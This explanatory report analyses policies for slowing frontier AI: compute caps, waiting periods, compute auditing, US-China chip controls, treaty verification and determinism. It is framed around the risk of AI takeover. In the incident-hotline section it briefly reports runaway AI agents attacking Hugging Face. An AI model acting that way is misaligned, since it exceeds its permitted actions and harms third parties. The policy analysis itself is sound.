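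The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk itself, if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors would get the same access as an employee and estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe in the coming period. The government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the cap by using a safer design, adding monitoring or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, and would have to slow down only if those measures were not enough. The cap could therefore restrict a company most at whatever stage is most dangerous.

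The project illustrates this with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, which the limit might bring down to about 40%. With three frontier companies, that allows each one an average risk of roughly 1% a month. The chance that three such companies cause a takeover within $m$ months is

$$1-0.99^{3m},$$

which reaches 40% after 17 months. If development takes 30 months at the same monthly limit, the chance rises to about 60%. Going slower therefore helps only if the monthly risk falls by more than enough to make up for the extra months, and a regulator would have to tighten the limit as the schedule stretched.

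Nobody can check an estimate like 1% a month against experience. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press them for higher ones for a company it disliked. A compute cap is much cruder, but it is the same for everyone.

### How long a delay could a compute cap buy?

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI-driven progress, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research and 19% serving customers.

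Cutting 64% to 15% is a reduction of about 4.3-fold. The formula that gave a sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut gives a slowdown of about threefold for this one:

$$4.3^{(e+b)/(1+b)}=4.3^{0.78}\approx 3.1.$$

If the explosion would otherwise start in three months, slowing research threefold adds roughly six. With more time to go, the delay grows, but not without limit, because the cap is a percentage and companies keep buying chips. If a company's total compute quadruples every year, 15% of it will equal today's 64% after about 13 months. From then on the company has as much research compute as it had before the cap. It is never further behind than the time its compute takes to recover, so a cap of $c$ percent can delay it by at most

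$$\frac{\ln(64/c)}{\ln 4}\text{ years}.$$

| Cap on capability research | Reduction from 64% | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2 months |
| 30% | 2.1-fold | 7 months |
| 15% | 4.3-fold | 13 months |
| 5% | 12.8-fold | 22 months |

If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the 15% cap could buy up to 19 months. A regulator could also lower the percentage as companies bought more chips. The AI Futures Project suggests lowering it whenever measured capabilities are advancing too fast. The starting figure of 64% is illustrative, and a company that already used half its compute to serve customers would lose less under the cap.

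The effect of SB 27 therefore depends heavily on the percentage left blank in the bill. A 50% cap would hardly slow anyone, while a 5% cap would be one of the strictest regulations any industry has faced. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might buy "quite optimistically, a year or so". They also worry that it would start too late. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027, a month after the cap would begin, and the rest of the team's medians are later in 2027.

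### Is a 14-day wait worth anything?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer control its AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. With 90-day waits, the longest initial wait that Amodei suggested for the law, the total would be 540 days, or about a year and a half.

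Both totals assume that no progress happens during a wait. In practice, people keep working, older models keep helping them, and the company can begin training the next model on methods it already has. Let $W$ be the wait, $n$ the number of generations, and $f$ the speed of research during the wait as a fraction of its speed with the new model's help. In each wait the company does work that would have taken it $fW$ days with the new model, so the total delay is

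$$nW(1-f).$$

| Speed of research during the wait | Six waits of 14 days | Six waits of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 days | 540 days |
| Half | 42 days | 270 days |
| 80% | 17 days | 108 days |

The bottom row is probably closest to the present. Several generations of models contributed to Anthropic's roughly twofold speedup, so the company would lose only part of that gain by going without the newest one for two weeks. Some of the wait may also overlap with safety tests that a company would run anyway before letting its staff use a new model.

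Amodei defends even a short delay on the grounds that it stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. A 14-day wait limits a company to 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait limits it to four. Neither limit restricts a company that releases a few models a year. If AI began designing a better successor every week, the four-round limit could matter a great deal, but the 26-round limit would probably take effect too late to help.

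Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the 14 days over time.

A waiting period also gives companies an incentive to keep their models from being covered. Amodei's version applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many steps that each look insignificant. SB 27 prevents this by restarting the wait whenever the developer changes a model's weights, but a company could then have to wait again after fixing a minor fault.

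### Can companies get around the limits?

A company could obey any of these rules on the chips an auditor can see and break it on the rest. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regulators therefore need verified accounts of all of a company's compute, even to enforce a waiting period that does not mention compute.

Larsen and Dean describe how the accounts would work. Software logs each job that runs on the company's chips, with its owner, the type of chip and the hours used. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and count any job that does both as capability research. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of 30 or so randomly chosen projects from the jobs it classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor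 checks the result.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error around 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company limited to 15% for capability research could really be using 21%, and the slowdown would shrink from about threefold to 2.4-fold. With a 5% cap, the same error would more than double the compute used for capability research, to 11%.

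SB 27 would rely on much weaker verification. Developers would publish reports with their compute allocations, but no independent party would have to verify them until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began. The regulator could not audit the companies in the meantime. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations, so one with several types of chip could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. A developer could also leave research to startups, which could use its newest models without a wait, and then buy the results.

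The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. The largest developers spend far more than $1 million a day on compute, so if the percentage is very low, breaking the rule could be cheaper than obeying it.

Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about an exemption for models trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough that a new model under this threshold can beat the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. That requires faster progress than the historical average. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3.5-fold a year, matching a nine-month-old model that used $10^{26}$ FLOP still takes about $3.9\times10^{25}$ FLOP. To get below the threshold in nine months, efficiency would have to improve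 about 21-fold a year. That rate is within Whitfill and colleagues' very wide range for algorithmic progress, but far above their central estimate.

A company might manage it anyway by training a small model specifically for AI research, or by training it on a large model's output. Any fixed threshold also allows more capable models as methods improve. Lawmakers could remove the exemption without burdening universities or small startups, because the bill's spending test already excludes them. But they would have to change that test too, because it counts only research on models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. A company could otherwise avoid the whole law by doing most of its research on smaller models.

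If Congress passed the Great American AI Act draft as written, its three-year override could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements, Newsweek notes. Amodei wants a federal law that lets states go further in most areas, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Who gains and who pays?

Axios reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry uses regulation to serve its own interests. Mowshowitz argues that this charge doesn't fit SB 27 and AB 1 because their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies, which puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

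That is a good answer for small competitors but a weaker one for large challengers. Suppose the leader has 2 million chips and a challenger has 500,000. Without a cap, the challenger could use 90% of its chips, or 450,000, to develop its next model. With a 15% cap, it could use only 75,000, while the leader could use 300,000. A uniform percentage cap benefits the company with the most chips because it prevents a challenger from making up for a smaller stock by giving up customers.

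Companies that slow down by agreement may also break competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. A law requiring a slowdown would avoid most of this risk, because companies would not need to make a deal with their rivals.

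Delaying AI progress delays its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does bring such cures, a year's delay will mean many more deaths. A compute cap offsets part of this loss by shifting chips to serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of chips that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so people get much more use out of existing models during the delay.

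A company can also expand safety research without delaying new capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and asks whether the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research or from customers. In the model, taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers early on reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research reduced it by less than one further percentage point.

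If this is right, the safety research matters far more than the delay. But the regulator in the model can postpone each capability only until a deadline and can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount, so the comparison provides little evidence about long delays. The result also depends on how reliably extra compute produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. The modeled policy would also have companies take chips away from paying customers, whereas the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would shift chips toward them and let companies keep earning.

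### What happens when the limits end?

Slowing AI progress now might lead to a sudden jump later. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, explains this objection by dividing the growth of training runs into two phases. At first, runs grow quickly because companies spend more on each one and get more out of each dollar. Once spending reaches the most that the leading company will pay, runs grow mainly as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Reaching that ceiling early leaves less room for a sudden jump later, when AI is more dangerous, and a limit during the first phase would preserve that room. Gloor favored immediate action despite this objection.

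Spending on compute is still growing fast, so the first phase is not over. Lifting a 15% cap could increase a company's capability research 4.3-fold overnight, which is about a year's normal growth. Its methods would also have fallen behind what its chips could support, so the next improvements would be easier to find. For a while, progress would be faster than if there had never been a cap. Ending the nine-month rule would have a similar effect, because companies would already have much better models to use for research.

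A government can reduce the jump by lifting the limit slowly. If it doubled the permitted share each year, from 15% to 30% and then 60%, research compute would take two years to return to its old share. This works only if the limit ends as planned, but limits often end because a court strikes them down or a new government repeals them.

People also keep what they learned during the delay, even if companies later catch up. If a cap delays dangerous models by a year and companies then make up six months of it, those models still arrive six months later, and safety researchers have had a year with the models just below them. The AI Futures Project considers catch-up a more serious problem for international agreements, which could last for decades while unused compute (what it calls "dry tinder") piles up.

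### Should governments prepare, slow down or stop?

IFP wants governments to prepare for a possible slowdown of AI research before deciding whether to impose one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research but are less certain how large the resulting speedup would be. They therefore recommend measures worth taking either way. For example, the United States would use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, so that both governments could act if the evidence became stronger.

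Preparing for a slowdown requires much less sacrifice than carrying one out, and a government that suddenly wanted a slowdown would have to improvise if no one had prepared. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects that governments will try to pace AI in the near future, and that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one.

It is hard to know when to stop preparing and start slowing down. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has fully automated programming, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. A government might also change its mind. But slowing down early has a drawback too, because it mostly lengthens the period before AI takes over research and adds less time to the dangerous period afterward. In August, some of the project's members thought slowing down aggressively at once was clearly good, while others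 thought it was neutral or only slightly good.

By December its position had hardened. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland argues that Amodei's plan is not enough because making superintelligence safe with high confidence will probably take many years, even with AI's help.

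Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely, that the world needs its benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Leicht argues that a country blunders if it halts and then has to restart from a worse position.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If one more year of research on models like today's would solve most of the problem, a 15% cap might buy enough time, and a long halt would give up a lot for little extra safety. If the work takes ten years, the cap would leave about nine years of it undone, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would make almost no difference. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, so it does not expect the United States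 to gain ten years by acting alone. In the project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and the delay depends on decisive action by both the American and Chinese governments.

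## Does one country's choice change the path, or only who leads?

A common objection to slowing down is that a rival will carry on. If the United States limits AI research and China doesn't, superintelligence might arrive almost as soon as it would have without the limits, but under Chinese control.

Game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help show when this objection holds. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. Leading is worth 100 points to a country, a tie is worth 60 and coming second is worth 20, while a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both hold back, the chance of disaster is 5%. In a low-risk world it rises to 10% if one country races and 15% if both do. In a high-risk world it rises to 50% and 60%. Multiplying the points by the chance of avoiding disaster gives these illustrative payoffs:

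| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 57 each | 57 each |
| Only one races | Racer 90, other 18 | Racer 50, other 10 |
| Both race | 51 each | 24 each |

In the low-risk world, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 90 instead of 57 if the rival holds back, and 51 instead of 18 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 51 each, although each would get 57 if both held back.

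In the high-risk world, a country that races alone gets 50, less than the 57 it would get from mutual restraint. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

$$57q+10(1-q)>50q+24(1-q),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

In this case, verification only has to reassure the two countries, but in the low-risk world it also has to deter cheating. A country that races secretly gets 90 if nobody notices, but only 51 if its rival finds out early and starts racing too. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of early detection exceeds about 85%.

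The choice also depends on how much second place is worth. If it were worth 50 points, holding back in the high-risk world would earn 25 against a racing rival, slightly more than the 24 from racing. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that AI with human-level general ability is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers, and that China treats AI as a means rather than an end. A government that doesn't see AI development as a race to a fixed goal has less to fear from being a few months behind.

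Governments act on the risk they perceive, so one that puts the chance of disaster at 15% may race even if the true figure is 60%. Both countries also start level in the game, but the United States is actually ahead and may be able to slow down for a while without losing its lead. Its chip export controls are meant to protect that lead, and they are the best test so far of how much one country can slow another's progress.

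### Four years of chip controls

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* covers the early controls, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the latest. In between, the US government both loosened and tightened the controls.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US stops sales of top AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and of the most advanced chipmaking equipment to China |
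| October 2023 | The ban expands to the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up a worldwide licensing system |
| April–August 2025 | The US stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allows them again |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
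| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | The US restricts chips for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

The November rule deals with Chinese companies that cannot buy restricted chips but can rent them over the internet from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Suppliers now need a license to sell restricted chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. By comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Suppliers also need a license to export restricted chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

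Smuggling is another way around the controls. In 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). It was one of several foreign companies they suspected of diverting chips to China. On December 3 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believes smuggling is happening, PBS News reported. Neither the investigation nor the testimony establishes how many chips have reached China.

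### How far behind is China?

Chinese developers have had much less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek has said that limited access to chips is a significant obstacle. It trained its R1 model with about $4\times10^{24}$ operations, at most a twenty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok-3, which came out a month later. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability 3.5-fold a year, they would take about two and a half years to make up for a 25-fold disadvantage.

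The measured lag in capability is much shorter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, K3 beat the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. On that ranking, China's lag was closer to one month than to eight. But users' preferences are a poor guide to how well a model handles a long research task.

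Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models also depend on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models arrive in jumps and rarely have matching scores. Comparing a Chinese model with the American one just above it gives a different answer from comparing it with the one just below. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines. Percentages can be especially misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, but scores bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test.

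When AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability. A model seven months behind the leader used to have half the leader's time horizon, but at the current doubling time it has about a quarter.

### Do controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

One country's choices probably change both the path and who leads. China's lag behind the US in AI has not clearly grown since US chip export controls began, but nobody can observe how short it would have been without them. DeepSeek built R1 with less compute than its US rivals had, which suggests that a chip shortage reduces a follower's capabilities less than it reduces its compute.

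According to Rhodium Group, American policymakers had already accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside of their policy by early 2025. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's Ascend AI chips, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it uses older ones to print each layer in several passes, which causes more defects. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that SMIC had raised the share of usable Ascend chips from 20% to 40% in about a year, which doubles the number of usable chips per wafer.

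The controls also had gaps. Western media reported on the planned memory restrictions six months before they took effect, so Huawei had time to stockpile. Japan and the Netherlands let their companies keep servicing machines already in Chinese factories. Those companies argued that Chinese engineers would quickly replace them if they left.

The export controls help China's chip industry learn by doing, because they give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, much as the US Navy gave the builders of light-water reactors their first orders. SMIC's engineers would keep what they have learned even if the controls were later lifted. The chips China couldn't buy will matter most if superintelligence arrives in 2027, because China's own industry will still be small. If it arrives around 2050, the controls' most important effect may be a stronger Chinese chip industry.

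### How followers learn from leaders

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek released the comparable R1 four months later. Once rivals know that an approach works, they have a better idea of where to look, and a company can hardly hide that it works while selling the product. DeepSeek in turn published R1's weights and described its training in detail, which helped developers everywhere, including in the United States.

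Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Releasing weights is one of the few AI decisions that nobody can reverse, because the developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies. Chip controls may have encouraged such releases in China. DW reports that Chinese companies responded to the restrictions by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology. If so, the controls affected the direction of Chinese AI as well as its pace.

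A follower can also train on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Distillation requires only access to the rival's product, whereas stealing the model's weights would give the follower the whole system at once. IFP wants the US government to help companies prevent distillation and to develop shared security guidelines for model weights.

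### What happens if the leader slows down?

The AI Futures Project infers that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have less to distill or steal. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lead is six months, China would be moving at about half its usual speed without new American work to learn from.

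The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is less optimistic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the American lead is also six months, this implies that China would not slow down at all.

A simple formula covers both views. Let $L$ be the lead in months, $v$ the follower's speed without any help as a fraction of its normal speed, and $s$ the leader's reduced speed as a fraction of its own. If the help shrinks in proportion to the leader's progress, the follower moves at $v+(1-v)s$ and catches up after

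$$\frac{L}{v(1-s)}\text{ months}.$$

With a six-month lead, this gives:

| | Leader halts | Leader slows threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Follower needs no help | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half the follower's speed comes from the leader | 12 months | 18 months |

A 15% cap on capability research would cause a roughly threefold slowdown. The United States could keep its lead for about nine months under such a cap, even if China needed no help.

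If the United States alone halted, the path would therefore change a little even in the worst case. Nobody would pass the current frontier for six months, and then China would take the lead and keep advancing at its usual speed. If half of China's speed depends on American progress, the frontier would not move for a year and would then advance more slowly, at least until China found other ways to speed up.

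The historical record somewhat supports the AI Futures Project's inference. Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the frontier with far less compute, which is easier to explain if they learn a great deal from the leaders. But good engineering could also explain part of it, since DeepSeek introduced several efficiency methods of its own. The "half" is closer to a guess than a measurement. There would be better evidence if American companies kept their best models internal for a while, because Chinese progress should then slow if the inference is right.

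The project also thinks that slowing down could lengthen the lead if companies used the time to improve security. Suppose racing would give the United States an eight-month lead, with a 60% chance that China steals the model and erases that lead. The average lead is then 3.2 months. If slowing down cuts the lead to five months but reduces the chance of theft to 20%, the average is four months.

### Is it worth giving up safety rules for a lead?

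*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must abandon AI safety rules to beat its rivals. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that this belief makes sense only if a faster country keeps its lead, rules slow companies down considerably, and getting ahead makes the country safer.

Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country might give up lasting safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. Environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, and Abiri credits them with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Deregulation could also make a country less safe, because dangerous capabilities spread to its enemies.

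The car example supports rules on testing and reporting much better than it supports a cap on research compute, which is meant to slow companies down. Short leads also make it less effective for one country to hold back alone, because a rival only months behind will soon be able to build the system that the cautious country refused to.

The best argument for keeping a lead is that a country can use it to be careful. IFP wants to extend the American lead to gain time and leverage for managing the risks of automated AI research. In the catch-up formula, doubling the lead doubles the time before a cautious leader is overtaken. Abiri's evidence that leads are short-lived does not refute this argument, because a temporary lead is enough.

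But the country has to use its lead to be more cautious. Companies may use it to get further ahead, and a rival cannot easily tell whether the leader is setting aside time for safety or trying to win outright. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On that view, a lead is a reason to avoid limits rather than an opportunity to adopt them.

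### The incident hotline

Even so, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government's statement uses the term "AI". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

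If runaway American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Chinese government might think the US government was responsible. A quick warning could prevent retaliation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI. However, Xi urged the countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

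None of these agreements limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centers. The hotline reduces the risk of accidental conflict, but it gives neither government much evidence about whether the other is racing.

### Two proposals for an international agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. The training run for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would exceed the upper limit. A US–China council would govern the treaty and try to bring in every other country, because Scher and colleagues think the next-closest competitor could otherwise catch up within a couple of years.

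Inspectors would mostly check chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ban threshold. Governments would trace new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, though chips with built-in monitoring might later make this less necessary.

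The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after three years those 16 chips could do in about ten weeks what once took them five years. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But a new method might need far less compute or come from someone outside this group, in which case the limits on chips would offer little protection.

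Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommended policy in *AI 2040*, would allow AI to keep improving slowly. Each country would regulate its own companies and check that the others did the same. Technicians would modify existing chips to run models but not train them, and countries would add hardware such as network taps, which record data moving between machines. Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research, but Plan A would require companies to publish all AI research. Openness would make cheating easier to spot, but a secret project could use the published results.

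Plan A also deals with the danger that a country might leave the agreement and suddenly use all its chips for research. Each side would be able to destroy computing capacity that the other built during the deal, perhaps with remote kill switches. The two sides might also put new data centers in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war.

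Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can show whether a country has broken the agreement but cannot give it a reason to stay. Governments would also have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and many of the systems needed do not exist yet. The threat to destroy chips does give countries some reason to stay, because it reduces what a country would gain by leaving. But it would not stop a government from leaving if that government thought the risk of disaster was low and had found a way to win with the chips it had before the deal.

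Waiting would make either proposal harder to carry out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or methods for spreading a training run across many sites, could make cheating much harder to detect. Export controls may add to the difficulty because they encourage China to build its own chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues plan to track new chips through the existing one, which only a few companies control.

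## Would much the same future arrive anyway?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives ten years late. Technological determinists would say that even this delay changes little, because humanity would eventually build much the same machines.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for determinism. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. They write about the full automation of work, not superintelligence in particular, but the argument applies to both. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by appealing to software engineers to join it.

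### Why the path might be fixed

People often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminum. British and German engineers separately demonstrated jet engines in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such coincidences were the rule, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They estimate that the compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

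Isolated societies also converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigated fields, street grids, money, tax officials and a professional army.

If AI can do any task, a country that refuses it falls behind the countries that adopt it. Barnett and colleagues think this competitive pressure also favors full automation over tools that help workers. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers, while even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person to push it around each room.

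Simultaneous discovery mainly shows that a single inventor is replaceable, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose $n$ teams work independently toward the same invention, each with a constant chance of success per month, and each would need 12 years on average if it were alone. The average wait for the first success is then $12/n$ years.

| Teams | Average wait | If one team quits | If every team works at half speed |
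|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| 6 | 2 years | 2.4 years | 4 years |
| 20 | 7 months | 8 months | 14 months |

If one of six teams quits on principle, that delays the invention by about five months, while a law or a chip shortage that halves every team's speed delays it by two years. Mechanize may be right that somebody else would do its work, but a rule that covered every team could still have a large effect.

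A list of inventions also leaves out whatever nobody invented. *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged, and concludes that technology can develop along more workable paths than people tend to assume. Barnett and colleagues count writing among the things that civilizations develop independently, but the Incas governed millions of people with knotted cords and no known script. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

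### A more limited determinism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a version of this view that is harder to dismiss, called military–economic adaptationism. Societies make different choices about technology, but they also compete. A society that turns down a useful weapon or a productive machine may lose territory or trade to a rival that adopted it, or may copy the rival to avoid that loss. Over a long enough period, the choices that survive are mostly the ones that helped societies compete. This competition doesn't determine what anyone decides in a given year, so a historian can find people choosing freely within a single decade even when the trend over ten centuries is one that no one chose.

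How long the freedom lasts depends on how much the technology helps. If an economy that adopts it gains 1% a year on one that doesn't, its relative size doubles in about 70 years. At 5% a year, doubling takes 14 years, and at 20% it takes less than four. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring very rapid growth. If they are right, Dafoe's long run could take four years or less.

The pressure to adopt varies, though. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because they fear attack or coercion. A treaty that eased the rivalry between the United States and China would therefore weaken one of the main reasons to break it. Kulveit similarly objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Mechanize's essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting as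 one, though he grants that it is not very coordinated at present. So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed on a hotline and a dialogue, which is far short of choosing a path together.

Selection also works only if the technology benefits whoever adopts it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that a machine likely to destroy its owner is worthless to them, so no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. People might still build it because they think the danger is small, or because the profits come years before the disaster. The determinist argument therefore depends partly on developers' and governments' changeable beliefs about the risk.

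Determinism is one of those beliefs. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If every AI company is convinced its rivals will build superintelligence regardless, each has a reason to go ahead, and the prediction comes true even if the outcome was avoidable.

### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

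Grace lists about ten technologies that she thinks people slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics, including gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning. But hardly anyone may use a technology simply because it isn't worth using, rather than out of restraint.

Supersonic passenger flight failed mostly because it was uneconomical. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in April 1973 a federal ban on supersonic flights over land took effect because of the noise. But Pan Am and TWA had already given up their options to buy the Anglo-French Concorde that January, months before the oil shock made its fuel much more expensive. The airlines knew the ban was coming, so it may have played some part in their decision. Still, Concorde carried only about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Airlines flew only 14 of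 them and retired the last in 2003.

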